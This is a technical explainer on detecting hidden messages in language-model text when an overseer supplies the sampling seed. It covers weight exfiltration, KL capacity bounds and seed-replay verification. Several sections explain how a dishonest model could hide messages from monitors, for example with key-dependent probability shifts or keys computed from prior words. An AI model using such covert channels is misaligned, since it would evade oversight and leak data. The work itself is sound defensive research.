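# Detecting hidden messages in language model text when the overseer controls the sampling randomness

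## How text sampled from a language model can carry a hidden message

Linguistic steganography means hiding a message inside text that looks ordinary. Language models have made it far easier. At each step of generating text, a model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and separate software, called the sampler, uses random numbers to pick one. Someone who controls those numbers can set them so that the chosen tokens encode a message, and the text itself will show no sign of it.

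An intruder on an AI operator's server could smuggle out the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, by hiding them in answers to customers. The model itself could hide notes to a later copy of itself in text that looks harmless to a human reviewer. One defence is for an overseer, rather than the suspect (the intruder or the model), to supply the random numbers used in sampling and check the text afterwards. The payload is the information the suspect tries to pass on unnoticed, and the receiver is whoever recovers it from the text. How well the defence works depends on where the payload enters the text, so this section follows the steps that generate a single token.

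### One token, step by step

Sampling has two steps, as Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, describe it: the model produces a probability distribution, and the sampler draws from it. The model starts from the context, which is everything in front of it, including the part of the answer that already exists. From the context it computes a score for each token in its vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It divides each score z by a number T, the temperature, takes the exponential, and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

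p(token) = exp(z / T) / sum of exp(z / T) over all tokens

The result is the next-token distribution. Suppose the vocabulary has only four tokens and the context ends with "The committee will meet on". The table gives made-up scores and the values computed from them at temperature 1.

| Token | Score | Probability | Stretch of the line from 0 to 1 | Log of probability | Gumbel noise | Log plus noise |
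|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.39 | 0.500 | 0 to 0.5 | −0.69 | 0.10 | −0.59 |
| Tuesday | 0.69 | 0.250 | 0.5 to 0.75 | −1.39 | 0.35 | −1.04 |
| Thursday | 0 | 0.125 | 0.75 to 0.875 | −2.08 | 2.05 | −0.03 |
| Friday | 0 | 0.125 | 0.875 to 1 | −2.08 | −0.40 | −2.48 |

Lowering the temperature concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and raising it spreads probability more evenly. Monday's probability rises to 0.73 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.37 at 2. At temperatures near zero, the model almost always emits the most likely token. Many systems also remove the least likely tokens before sampling.

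One of the two samplers in common use is the inverse probability transform, which Ollama and Hugging Face's software use. It divides the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each token, with each segment as long as its token's probability. It then draws a random number between 0 and 1 and outputs the token whose segment contains that number. For example, after "The committee meets on", 0.62 might select "Tuesday" and 0.31 might select "Monday".

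The serving software vLLM uses the Gumbel-max trick, which draws a separate random number for every token from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It adds each number to the logarithm of that token's probability and chooses the token with the largest sum. In the table, Thursday is chosen because it drew a large number, but its chance of being chosen is still exactly one in eight. *STEALTH* (Fleshman, 2026) describes the same procedure as a race in which each token gets a random finishing time and more likely tokens tend to finish sooner. A small change in one token's probability can change the outcome only if the race was close, whereas on the line from 0 to 1 it can move the boundaries of every later stretch.

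The random numbers are rarely truly random. A generator computes them all from one short number, the seed. Rinberg and colleagues describe hashing the seed with the token's position to get the randomness for that position. The sampler appends each chosen token to the context and repeats the process until the response ends. Running the same model on the same context with the same seed produces the same response, apart from occasional differences caused by rounding in the hardware.

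The distribution and the random number together determine the token, so anyone who wants a different token has to change one or the other. If the number is 0.62 and the sender needs Monday, a dishonest sampler can replace the number with 0.31. A sender who cannot change the number must get the model to raise Monday's probability from 0.50 to above 0.62.

### The test that hidden text has to pass

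Steganography hides the existence of a message, while encryption hides only its content. The standard example comes from Gustavus Simmons, who described it in 1983. Two prisoners, Alice and Bob, want to plan an escape, but a warden reads everything they send each other. If he notices a code, both go into solitary confinement, so their letters have to look ordinary.

"Look like" needs a definition, and Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, offers the one that most later work uses. The warden faces a statistical test between two explanations of the letter in his hand. Either it is covertext, an innocent message from a distribution P<sub>C</sub>, or it is stegotext, a message with hidden content from a distribution P<sub>S</sub>. Cachin measures the security of the scheme by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two:

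D(P<sub>C</sub> ‖ P<sub>S</sub>) = sum over all messages x of P<sub>C</sub>(x) · log₂ [P<sub>C</sub>(x) / P<sub>S</sub>(x)]

The divergence is zero exactly when the distributions are identical. A scheme with zero divergence is perfectly secure, meaning the warden can only guess whether a letter hides a message. A divergence above zero still limits how reliably he can tell. If he must never accuse an innocent prisoner and the divergence is ε bits, he misses a hidden message with probability at least 2<sup>−ε</sup>. For a divergence of 0.1 bits, that is at least 93 per cent.

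The warden can detect a scheme more reliably after seeing more messages. Cachin shows that over n independent messages, the lowest miss rate the warden can achieve shrinks roughly as 2<sup>−nε</sup>. A scheme with a divergence of only 0.01 bits per message is quite safe for one message, but after a thousand messages a warden with the right test could miss it only about one time in a thousand. Anyone who plans to send many messages therefore has a strong reason to want a divergence of exactly zero.

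Cachin warns that the definition is useful only if it describes normal traffic accurately. A message encrypted with a one-time pad looks like random bits, so it counts as perfectly secure if the prisoners normally send random bits, but no warden would let them do that.

In 2002, *Provably Secure Steganography*, by Hopper, Langford and von Ahn, redefined security for wardens with limited computing power. The warden may know everything about the method except the key that Alice and Bob share, and may draw as many samples of ordinary traffic as he likes. He then chooses messages for Alice to hide and receives either her real stegotexts or ordinary samples of the same length. The scheme is secure if no efficient warden can tell which he received noticeably better than by chance. This requirement is weaker than zero divergence but practical, since everyday encryption is also secure only against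 opponents with limited computing power.

For years, these definitions were hard to apply to ordinary English because nobody had a way to sample from it. Alice needs to produce normal traffic on demand, and Hopper and colleagues prove in a later journal version that secure steganography requires the ability to sample from the channel. In the 2002 paper, they acknowledge that the sampler might have to be a human, who can't be returned to an earlier point and asked for another sample. Language models weren't built for this purpose, but they solved the problem because they output the full probability distribution over the next token at every step.

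This kind of steganography works best where readers already expect model output. *Meteor* (Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues, 2021) claims only that its stegotext is indistinguishable from ordinary model output, which may still differ from human writing. That difference could expose a dissident who posts on a web forum, but it doesn't help an overseer who inspects an AI system's answers, because those are expected to be model output.

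### Why control of the random numbers is enough

*Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives perhaps the plainest statement of the principle. Suppose a source has produced a text, and several other texts were equally likely. Alice can put all of these texts, including the original, in an agreed order and send the one whose position matches her secret. Each text still appears as often as before, so a statistical test can't detect the message.

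The same idea applies to the random number that a language model's sampler uses. Written in binary, a random number between 0 and 1 is a string of coin flips, and a well-encrypted message looks like one too. If the encrypted message replaces the coin flips, each token keeps its probability exactly. In the four-token example, Monday still comes out half the time. But a receiver who can compute the same distribution can now recover digits of the encrypted message from each token. If the token is Monday, the number began with the binary digit 0. Tuesday means that it began with 10, Thursday with 110 and Friday with 111.

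The receiver learns one bit half the time, two bits a quarter of the time, and three bits otherwise, for an average of 1.75 bits per token. This equals the entropy of the distribution, the standard measure of how uncertain the next token is. The receiver sees only the text, so he cannot learn more bits from it than its entropy, and perfect security requires that entropy to be the same as in ordinary text. No perfectly secure scheme can therefore average more than the entropy of the honest distribution. *A High-Capacity and Secure Disambiguation Algorithm for Neural Linguistic Steganography* (2025) adds that the limit is the entropy of the visible text rather than of the token sequence, because different token sequences can produce the same string of letters and a reader of the string cannot tell them apart.

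How much hidden data a token can carry depends on the temperature and the subject matter. The four-token distribution has 1.19 bits of entropy at temperature 0.5 and 1.94 bits at temperature 2. Kaptchuk and colleagues give the example of a sentence about the largest carnivore of the Cretaceous. After "Tyrannosaurus", the next token will almost certainly be "Rex", so it can carry almost no hidden data. Pang and Bai (2025), in *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling*, put the typical entropy of the Mistral model's distribution between 0.91 and 1.05. They don't give a unit, but if they mean bits per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens could carry about 1,000 bits, or 125 characters of plain text. That is easily enough for a password, but a terabyte of model weights would need about eight billion such answers.

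The toy example works exactly because its probabilities are halves, quarters and eighths. A real model's probabilities usually aren't, so early schemes for language models changed the distribution slightly to make the message fit. Three notable schemes address this problem.

Meteor, from Kaptchuk and colleagues, samples tokens using the encrypted message in place of random bits. The receiver runs a copy of the same model and infers those bits from the tokens. The number of bits each token carries rises and falls with its entropy, so a predictable token, such as "Rex" after "Tyrannosaurus", only slows the transmission slightly. Meteor wastes some capacity because it encodes each token separately and discards any capacity left over.

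Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022) prove in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling* that a scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it comes from a coupling. A coupling can be written as a table with one row for each possible encrypted message and one column for each possible text. Each cell gives the probability that its message and text occur together. Each row adds up to the probability of its message, and each column adds up to the probability that the model would produce its text with no message hidden.

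Some couplings carry more information than others. The amount equals the entropy of the messages, plus the entropy of the texts, minus the entropy of the whole table. The messages are uniformly random and perfect security fixes the distribution of the texts, so the best scheme is the one whose table has the least entropy. Suppose the messages are two bits long and the texts are the four days of the week. If the day does not depend on the message, the table has 3.75 bits of entropy and the day carries 2 + 1.75 − 3.75 = 0 bits. The best possible table has 2.25 bits of entropy, so the day carries 1.5 bits. With three-bit messages, the best table lets the day carry 1.75 bits, which is all of its entropy. The distribution of days is the same in every case, so someone who reads only the days sees no difference.

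Finding the best table exactly is computationally hard, so Schroeder de Witt and colleagues use an approximation that keeps the column totals exact. They tested it on GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. The measured divergence was on the order of the computer's rounding error, many orders of magnitude lower than for three earlier methods, including Meteor. Their method also generally carried more information per step.

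*Discop* (Ding, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes another method with the same goal. The method makes several copies of the distribution by rotating the stretches along the line from 0 to 1, and the message determines which copy the sampler uses. Each token has the same total length in every copy, so its probability never changes.

Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, have since reported a method with zero KL divergence that uses around 100 per cent of the available entropy, at up to about 1,555 bits per second on GPT-2. The sender may not need to see the model's probabilities. Pang and Bai's method works through any model interface that accepts a seed from the user and returns tokens, which is a good reason to ask who sets the seed.

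A practical weakness of all three named schemes is that the receiver must reproduce the sender's probabilities bit for bit. Fleshman tested Discop and an older scheme, arithmetic coding, with three families of current open models. A receiver who replayed the computation on identical hardware decoded every message, but one who used a different type of graphics processor decoded none. Overseers can't rely on this weakness for protection, because Fleshman's paper also presents a scheme that survives such mismatches, even when the receiver runs a smaller model from the same family.

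No classifier or careful human reader will find the message from the text alone if the sender picks the random numbers and uses one of these schemes properly. The overseer needs to know something about how the text was generated, most obviously which random numbers were used.

### A compromised sampler and a dishonest model

Rinberg and colleagues study an intruder who has taken over the server on which an honest model runs. A large provider may send hundreds of gigabytes a day out of its data centres, which gives the intruder plenty of traffic in which to hide a message. The model computes its usual probabilities, but the intruder's sampler picks tokens that encode the hidden message. Once the sampling seed is on record, only one token is correct at each position (rounding aside), so an overseer can run the same model on the same text and check whether the server emitted that token.

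A dishonest model run by an honest sampler can't use any of the 1.75 bits available to a dishonest sampler, because it has no access to the random numbers and doesn't control how the sampler uses them. It does control the next-token distribution. Suppose the context contains a password that the model should not reveal, and the model raises Monday's probability from 0.50 to 0.65 whenever a certain bit of the password is 1. When the sampler draws 0.62, the output is Monday if the bit is 1 and Tuesday if it is 0. A change in the next-token distribution that depends on the value of the payload is a payload-dependent shift.

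Rerunning the model does not expose a message that the model hides by shifting its own probabilities. The same model shifts them in the same way on the same context, so the seed again selects "Monday", which matches the text the overseer is checking. Rinberg and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they write that their scheme gives no protection against a model that reveals its own weights as intended behaviour. To see the shift, an overseer has to find out what the distribution would have been with a different password. This requires a second run on a counterfactual context, which is a copy of the real one with a decoy in place of the password.

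Neither check can replace the other. If only the sampler is hiding messages, comparing the model's probabilities across contexts will find nothing wrong, because the sampler doesn't change those probabilities. If the sampler and the model are both hiding messages, the overseer needs both checks. The main case here is a model that hides messages, which is much harder to deal with. How many bits such a model can still send by shifting its probabilities, when someone else draws the random numbers, is a separate question.

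### The same problem in cryptography

Simmons described a cryptographic version of this problem in 1983. In his paper, the warden lets the prisoners attach an authentication code to each letter, so that Bob can be sure Alice wrote it. The warden reads the letters and finds nothing objectionable, but each letter has more than one valid code, and Alice's choice among them carries the hidden message. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. Many digital signature schemes also have one, because the signer is supposed to choose a new random number for each signature, and nobody else can tell whether it was chosen at random.

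The remedies all target the sender's free choice of randomness. In 1988 Yvo Desmedt proposed subliminal-free protocols, in which the warden helps produce the authenticated message, so the sender no longer chooses the randomness alone. In 2014, after the Snowden disclosures, Bellare, Paterson and Rogaway studied what they called algorithm-substitution attacks, in which an attacker replaces a user's encryption program with one that leaks the key through its supposedly random choices but otherwise works as usual. They recommended encryption with unique ciphertexts, where only one output will decrypt correctly for a given key, message and internal state of the program, so a tampered program cannot leak the key by choosing among valid ciphertexts. A year later Mironov and Stephens-Davidowitz introduced the cryptographic reverse firewall, a device that sits between a possibly compromised computer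 and the outside world and re-randomises each outgoing message, which destroys anything the computer hid in its random choices.

Supplying the seed works much like requiring unique ciphertexts, because a given distribution and random number allow only one token. But an encryption scheme has a public specification from which anyone can work out what an honest program would send, and a language model has no such specification for its distribution. The honest probability of "Monday" is whatever an honest model would have computed, and the overseer has only the suspect model's own figure for it.

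## How much can still be hidden when the overseer draws the tokens

A dishonest model with an honest sampler can send a payload only by shifting its own probabilities, so the number of bits it can send depends on how far it shifts them. If the receiver does not have the random numbers, each bit he learns requires, on average, at least one bit of KL divergence in the model's distributions. This bound is a mathematical derivation from identities that Polyanskiy and Wu prove in their university textbook *Information Theory* (2023). The numbers come from applying those identities to made-up distributions.

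### From shifted probabilities to hidden bits

The payload M might be a password in the context, and the rest of the context is fixed. For each possible payload m, the model has a distribution P<sub>m</sub> over whole responses. The overseer's random numbers are independent of M and the sampler uses them correctly, so when M = m, the response X is a sample from P<sub>m</sub>. The receiver sees only X.

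Before it arrives, the receiver expects it to follow the average of all the P<sub>m</sub>, with likelier passwords counting for more. Call this average P̄. Now a response x arrives. If P<sub>m</sub> gives x twice the probability that P̄ gives it, the receiver should double his probability that the password is m. If the ratio is four, he should double it twice. The base-2 logarithm of the ratio counts the doublings, and its average over all passwords and responses is the mutual information between M and X:

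I(M;X) = average over m and x of log₂ [P<sub>m</sub>(x) / P̄(x)] = average over m of D(P<sub>m</sub> ‖ P̄)

The second equality holds because the KL divergence is the average of the logarithm over responses drawn from P<sub>m</sub>. If there are 1,024 equally likely passwords, the receiver needs 10 bits to identify the right one, and 3 bits of mutual information leave him needing 7 more on average.

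An overseer can't easily compute P̄, since that would mean running the model with every possible password. Fortunately any other distribution Q will do, provided it doesn't depend on the payload. One candidate is the distribution the model computes when a decoy, chosen without looking at the real password, stands in the password's place. The ratio P<sub>m</sub>/Q equals P<sub>m</sub>/P̄ times P̄/Q, and logarithms turn the product into a sum, so

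average of D(P<sub>m</sub> ‖ Q) = I(M;X) + D(P̄ ‖ Q)

Polyanskiy and Wu call this the golden formula. A KL divergence is never negative, so dropping the last term gives the bound:

I(M;X) ≤ average of D(P<sub>m</sub> ‖ Q)

If Q is the distribution of honest text, the dropped term D(P̄ ‖ Q) measures how far text with hidden messages lies from text without them. It is Cachin's measure with the two distributions swapped, and both versions are zero exactly when P̄ = Q. The golden formula therefore splits the model's total shift into the information it passes and the statistical trace it leaves in the text.

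Suppose the model raises Monday's probability from 0.50 to 0.65 whenever a certain bit of the password is 1, and scales the other days down in proportion. The divergence from the honest distribution is 0.066 bits when the password bit is 1 and zero when it is 0, so the average is 0.033 bits. Of this, 0.017 bits are information about the password. The other 0.016 bits are the trace, which arises because Monday's overall probability is now 0.575 instead of 0.50. If the model also lowered Monday's probability to 0.35 when the password bit is 0, there would be no trace, and all of the divergence would be information about the password.

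The argument uses the overseer's control of the random numbers only to establish that the response is a fair draw from P<sub>m</sub>. That is false if the sampler is dishonest. Such a sampler can send 1.75 bits with each of the four-token choices while the model's probabilities stay exactly the same for every payload. The divergence on the right of the bound is then zero, so it does not measure how much information is sent.

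The bound counts every influence of the payload on the response, including innocent ones. It is also an average over payloads, so a low value can hide a bad case. Suppose that just one of 1,024 equally likely passwords makes the model produce a response it would never otherwise produce. The mutual information is only about 0.01 bits, but that response reveals all 10 bits of the password.

A cleverer receiver can't get around the bound, because the data-processing inequality implies that nothing he computes from the response can contain more information about the payload than the response itself does. The KL bound also covers every encoder that works through the model's probabilities, including ones nobody has invented, while testing covers only known encoders. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) describes a filter for the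 messages an AI agent sends out, and measures what still leaks as the mutual information between the bits an encoder embedded and the bits its decoder recovered. In a test with fifteen working encoders, the filter reduced the leak to zero for every channel except the average brightness of images, but an untested encoder might leak more. Metere doesn't claim to prove that no secret can leak, since an agent can always signal one bit by sending a message or staying silent. The filter is meant to make the channel too slow to be useful, and the KL bound suits that aim too.

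### Adding up the tokens of a response

Nobody can list the probabilities of all possible responses, but the bound doesn't require it. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Logarithms again turn the product into a sum, and the chain rule for KL divergence follows:

D(P<sub>m</sub> ‖ Q) = sum over positions of the average of D(next-token distribution under P<sub>m</sub> ‖ next-token distribution under Q)

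Both distributions at a position are conditioned on the same preceding text, and the average is over preceding texts drawn from P<sub>m</sub>, which are the texts the model produces when the payload is m. An overseer can therefore take an existing response, compute the divergence at each position and add up the results. The sum is an unbiased estimate of D(P<sub>m</sub> ‖ Q) for that response's payload m, although estimating the bound on real traffic raises other problems.

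The chain rule does not assume that the tokens are independent, so it still applies when a model sets each distribution based on the tokens already drawn. If the token drawn for one digit of the payload encodes the wrong value, the model can encode that digit again a few words later. It can also delay encoding a digit until a sentence in which several continuations are equally natural. Every such attempt still adds to the sum because it needs its own shift in the distribution.

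The sum also covers the length of the response, since the model ends a response by emitting a special token, whose probability it sets like any other. The sum doesn't cover the time the server takes to reply or anything else outside the text. Rinberg and colleagues assume there are no such side channels, and the KL bound needs the same assumption.

### A choice between two tokens

Suppose the next token is either "Monday" or "Tuesday", and an honest model would give each a probability of 0.50. A dishonest model gives "Monday" a probability of 0.55 when the next digit of its hidden message is 1, and 0.45 when the digit is 0. Both digits are equally likely, as in an encrypted message.

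A sender who controls the sampler would pass one full bit with this token. The dishonest model passes far less. The receiver sees the digit through noise, because the token disagrees with the digit 45 per cent of the time. Engineers call this a binary symmetric channel, and the information it carries is 1 minus the entropy of a coin that lands heads 45 per cent of the time:

I = 1 − 0.9928 = 0.0072 bits

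The bound gives the same figure, 0.0072 bits, which is the divergence of both 0.55/0.45 and 0.45/0.55 from 0.50/0.50. The two shifts average out to the honest distribution, so they can't be detected from the text alone, and the bound is exact.

The receiver can learn at most about 7 bits from 1,000 such tokens, whereas a dishonest sampler would have sent 1,000 bits. Sending even 7 bits reliably takes a good error-correcting code. If the model repeats each of seven bits over 143 tokens and the receiver takes a majority vote, about one bit in nine will be wrong.

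The receiver can learn more if he has the random numbers. Suppose the sampler outputs Monday whenever its number falls below Monday's probability. With a number of 0.30 it outputs Monday for either digit, and with 0.80 it outputs Tuesday for either digit, so the receiver knows that these tokens tell him nothing about the digit. But a number between 0.45 and 0.55 gives Monday if the digit is 1 and Tuesday if it is 0. One number in ten falls in that range, and each time the receiver learns the digit. On average he gets 0.10 bits per token, or 100 bits over 1,000 tokens.

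The table extends the example to other shifts. The last two columns give the smallest average number of tokens that could carry a 128-bit encryption key. A dishonest sampler could send the same key in 128 tokens.

| Monday's probability for digit 1 and digit 0 | Bits per token without the random numbers | Bits per token with them | Tokens for a 128-bit key without them | Tokens for a 128-bit key with them |
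|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.49 | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 444,000 | 6,400 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.0072 | 0.10 | 17,700 | 1,280 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.029 | 0.20 | 4,400 | 640 |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 680 | 256 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 1 | 128 | 128 |

With the random numbers, the information grows in proportion to the shift, because doubling the shift doubles the range of numbers for which the digit determines the token.

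Without them, it grows with the square of the shift, at least for small shifts. The receiver has to distinguish a slight excess of Mondays or Tuesdays from chance variation. Over 100 tokens, a shift of 0.05 produces five extra Mondays, but the number of Mondays in 100 fair draws typically differs from 50 by about five. The excess grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the chance variation grows only with its square root, so if the model halves its shift, the receiver needs four times as many tokens to detect it equally well.

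The algebra agrees. Write the shift as ε, so that the probabilities are ½ + ε and ½ − ε. In the formula for the divergence, the gain on one token and the loss on the other cancel to first order, which leaves

D ≈ 2ε² / ln 2

For ε = 0.05, the divergence is 0.0072 bits. Polyanskiy and Wu prove more generally that the divergence shrinks with the square of the shift for almost any pair of distributions. It is approximately the sum of each token's squared change in probability divided by its honest probability, with the total then divided by 2 ln 2. A change of 0.05 therefore adds much more divergence on a rare token than on a common one.

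For a given total shift in token probabilities, a model can send the most hidden information by concentrating the shift in as few tokens as possible. Ten shifts of 0.05 send a total of 0.07 bits to a receiver who doesn't have the random numbers, while one shift of 0.50 sends a whole bit. However, a jump in a token's probability from 0.50 to 1 is also the easiest change for an overseer to notice.

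### Who else must not have the random numbers

The KL bound fails for a receiver who has the random numbers. He learns 0.10 bits per token from a divergence of 0.0072, about fourteen times what the bound would allow. The ratio grows as the shift gets smaller, reaching about seventy at a shift of 0.01. An overseer who added up the divergences in a response and got 7 bits would badly underestimate such a receiver, who could learn 100.

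Rinberg and colleagues draw the same distinction for compromised servers. They define a security game in which a sender tries to get a random string past a warden. The receiver gets the text and the sampling seed in one version of the game, and only the text in the other. They can prove tighter limits for the text-only version. How a receiver might learn the seed depends in practice on who generates and stores it.

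With more than two tokens, how much a receiver who has the random numbers can learn also depends on the sampler. In the earlier example, the four days have probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.125 and 0.125. If the model moves 0.05 of probability from Friday to Monday when the digit is 1 and changes nothing when it is 0, a receiver without the random numbers learns 0.0054 bits per token. But on the line from 0 to 1, lengthening Monday's stretch also shifts the stretches for Tuesday and Thursday. Three boundaries move by 0.05 each, so the digit decides the token for 15 per cent of the random numbers, and a receiver who has them learns 0.15 bits per token.

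With the Gumbel-max trick, the scores for Tuesday and Thursday stay the same, and the digit changes the chosen token only about 7 per cent of the time. In general, moving probability δ under Gumbel-max changes the token in at most 2δ/(1 + δ) of draws, which is just under 2δ. The line sampler has no such guarantee. If hundreds of unlikely tokens lie between the one that gains probability and the one that loses it, and each has a stretch shorter than the shift, nearly every draw in between lands on a different token. An overseer who fears that the seed may leak therefore has a good reason to prefer Gumbel-max.

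The model must not know the numbers in advance either. Suppose it needs Monday and can see that the next number is 0.52. It only has to raise Monday's probability from 0.50 to just above 0.52. Half the time the number already gives the right token, and the model doesn't have to shift anything. It could therefore control every choice between Monday and Tuesday and pass a full bit per token, even to a receiver who sees only the text. The average divergence from the honest distribution would be just 0.14 bits. The bound fails because the response is no longer a fair draw from a distribution that the model fixed without knowing the number.

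### The ceiling stays where it was

Even when the overseer supplies the random numbers, a model can pass one hidden bit per token, the same rate as with a dishonest sampler. It does this by putting all its probability on the token it needs, so that the random numbers can't change which token is drawn (last row of the table). Controlling the random numbers therefore does not guarantee that hidden capacity falls by a factor of a hundred or more.

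Such a model doesn't have to produce odd text either. Half the digits of an encrypted payload are 1 and half are 0, so Monday and Tuesday still come up equally often. In the four-day example, the model reads the next digits of the encrypted payload and puts a probability of 1 on the day that a dishonest sampler would have picked for them. Each day still appears as often as it should, and the receiver learns 1.75 bits on average, the full entropy of the honest distribution. If the text can be odd, the model can send more, up to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, which is nearly 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens.

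The calculation assumes that the model can encrypt and encode the message as it writes. A real model may be much worse at this, but the overseer's random numbers do not stop a model that can do it.

When the overseer draws the tokens, the evidence moves to the next-token distribution, because the hidden message now has to pass through it. If a model hides one bit by giving a token a probability of 1 where an honest model would give it 0.50, an overseer who can read the distribution can see the difference. The divergence at that token is also one bit. An outside customer who receives only the text cannot see the distribution.

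### Finding the shift, in the text or in the probabilities

The difference is clearest for small shifts, such as the earlier example of 0.55 and 0.45. An overseer who has the model's probabilities and knows they should be 0.50 each can see the shift at the first position where it occurs, as long as it is larger than the numerical noise. Rinberg and colleagues trace this noise to the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which varies with how many requests the server is handling at once.

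An overseer with only the text has a harder job. Suppose he knows at each position which of the two days the dishonest model would favour. Each token then gives him an average of 0.0072 bits of evidence, and each bit doubles the odds that the model is dishonest. Odds of 100 to 1 take 6.6 bits, or about 920 tokens on average. After 920 tokens, the evidence could easily be as weak as 5 to 1 or as strong as 2,000 to 1 by chance. He also has to know that the honest probability was 0.50, which he can't learn from the text.

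The model can remove even this by making the direction of the shift depend on a key. Suppose the model and the receiver share a secret sequence of random digits. When the payload digit matches the key digit, the model raises the probability of Monday, and when they differ, it raises the probability of Tuesday. To anyone without the key, the direction at each position is a fair coin flip, whatever the payload. Monday comes up half the time, with no pattern from one token to the next, so no amount of text contains any evidence. Polyanskiy and Wu give a simple example in which a secret coin flip decides whether to reverse a fair bit. The result carries no information about the bit for someone who didn't see the coin, but one full bit for someone who did.

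The model and the receiver may not need to exchange a key. A model could compute the key digits from the preceding words with a function that is hard to guess, and a later copy of the same model could compute them again from the same words. The text would then contain evidence of the hidden message in the strict mathematical sense, but an overseer who can't work out the function couldn't use it.

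The KL bound holds even if the model and the receiver share a key. It applies separately to each value of the key, so a receiver who has the key but not the random numbers still learns at most 0.0072 bits per token. The model applies the key when it sets the probabilities, so the overseer can measure the key's effect. The overseer uses the random numbers afterwards to draw the tokens, so no measurement of the probabilities can reveal who else has those numbers.

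With the payload and the key digits fixed, the model's probability for Monday is still 0.55 or 0.45 at every position, never 0.50. An overseer without an honest model for comparison can detect this by swapping the payload for a decoy and rerunning the same text. If the decoy has a different digit at that position, Monday's probability changes by 0.10. If it has the same digit, the probability stays the same, so an overseer who checks one position with one random decoy misses the shift half the time. With ten independently chosen random decoys, the chance that all of them match the real digit is about one in a thousand.

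## The case for replaying the sampling with a known seed

If a sampler hides a message but still picks each token as often as the model's probabilities require, no one can detect the message from the text alone. An overseer who knows the seed still can, because the seed and the probabilities together determine which token should appear at each position.

In the example with four days, a sampler that picks the day according to a hidden message matches the seed's choice only by coincidence, with probability 0.5² + 0.25² + 0.125² + 0.125², or 34 per cent. It would match on ten such tokens in a row about once in 43,000 attempts. In published tests, honest servers mismatch on roughly 2 per cent of tokens or fewer. A dishonest sampler also matches on nearly certain tokens, such as "Rex" after "Tyrannosaurus", but those carry almost no hidden data.

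Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) in effect tested this in *DiFR*. They wanted to catch companies that serve a model incorrectly, and one fault they simulated was a server using the wrong seed. A sampler that replaces the prescribed random numbers with an encrypted message looks the same as one using the wrong seed, because its tokens are also fair draws unrelated to the recorded seed. On two models of 8 billion parameters each, their method distinguished wrong-seed text from honest text after 100 to 500 tokens.

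### Replaying a response

The replay check that Rinberg and colleagues propose has five steps.

1. The gateway between the model's server and the customers logs each prompt, output and seed, with the version of the model and the code.
2. A separate verification server, which the intruder does not control, picks logged responses at random. If 1 per cent of responses carry hidden data, 460 random picks will include at least one of them with 99 per cent probability.
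3. The verification server joins the prompt and the output and runs the model over the whole text in a single parallel pass, called a prefill, which is cheaper than generating the text. The pass yields the next-token distribution at every position.
4. At each position, it recomputes the random numbers from the seed, applies the same sampler with the same settings, and obtains the prescribed token.
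5. It compares this token with the one the server sent, and scores any difference.

The overseer can replay the sampling in a prefill, where the context at each position is the text the server sent. A mismatch at one position then doesn't affect the comparison at the next. Generating the response again would work badly, because one different token changes the context for everything after it. If one run continues "the cat sat" with "on" and the other with "beside", the rest of the two texts can't be compared.

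The overseer can check any past request as long as he still has the model, because the log contains everything else the check needs. The 2026 conference version of *DiFR* calls this retroactive verification. The intruder must not be able to choose the seed, alter the log or predict which responses the overseer will check.

Checks that don't use the seed are easier to fool. One such check measures how surprising the text is to the model on average. Karvonen and colleagues defeated it by serving a degraded model and adjusting its temperature until the average surprise was right. The check then did little better than chance, while their seed-based check still worked. Other methods record a compressed fingerprint of the model's internal activations, which the overseer compares with one from his own run. These methods are very good at detecting a substituted model, sometimes within two tokens,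 but they can't detect dishonest sampling, because whoever runs the sampler can choose any tokens, run the correct model over them and submit genuine fingerprints.

### Scoring a mismatch

Honest servers don't always return the prescribed token, because computers round as they add, and the order of addition affects the result. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 changes nothing. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A graphics processor splits long sums differently depending on the hardware, the software and the number of requests it handles together, so the model's scores differ slightly between the original run and the replay. This usually doesn't change the chosen token, but it can reverse the order of two tokens that are almost tied, which produces a benign mismatch.

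An overseer who flagged every mismatch would raise false alarms very often. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) reports benign mismatches in only 0.40 to 1.75 per cent of tokens across four models, but 41 to 87 per cent of responses contained at least one.

The size of the mismatch is more informative. With the Gumbel-max trick, the overseer can recompute each token's total of log probability and noise, and measure how far the emitted token's total was below the highest. In the first section's example, "Thursday" had the highest total, −0.03, and "Monday" had the second highest, −0.59. If the server sent "Monday", the gap is 0.56.

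Token-DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, uses this gap directly as its score, up to a maximum that stops a few extreme tokens from dominating. It averages the scores over many tokens and compares the average with honest runs. Rinberg and colleagues turn the gap into a probability instead. They assume that numerical noise adds a random error of typical size σ to each token's score, and ask how likely it is that such errors would have made the emitted token win. They call the result the fixed-seed sampling likelihood. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues give a compact formula that compares the emitted token only with the prescribed one:

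score = ln Φ(−gap / (σ√2))

Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, and the formula includes √2 because both tokens have errors. The table shows the formula's results for the four days.

| Token the server sent | Gap to Thursday | Score if σ = 1 | Score if σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thursday (prescribed) | 0 | −0.69 | −0.69 |
| Monday | 0.56 | −1.06 | −10.2 |
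| Tuesday | 1.01 | −1.44 | −28.4 |
| Friday | 2.45 | −3.18 | −153.8 |

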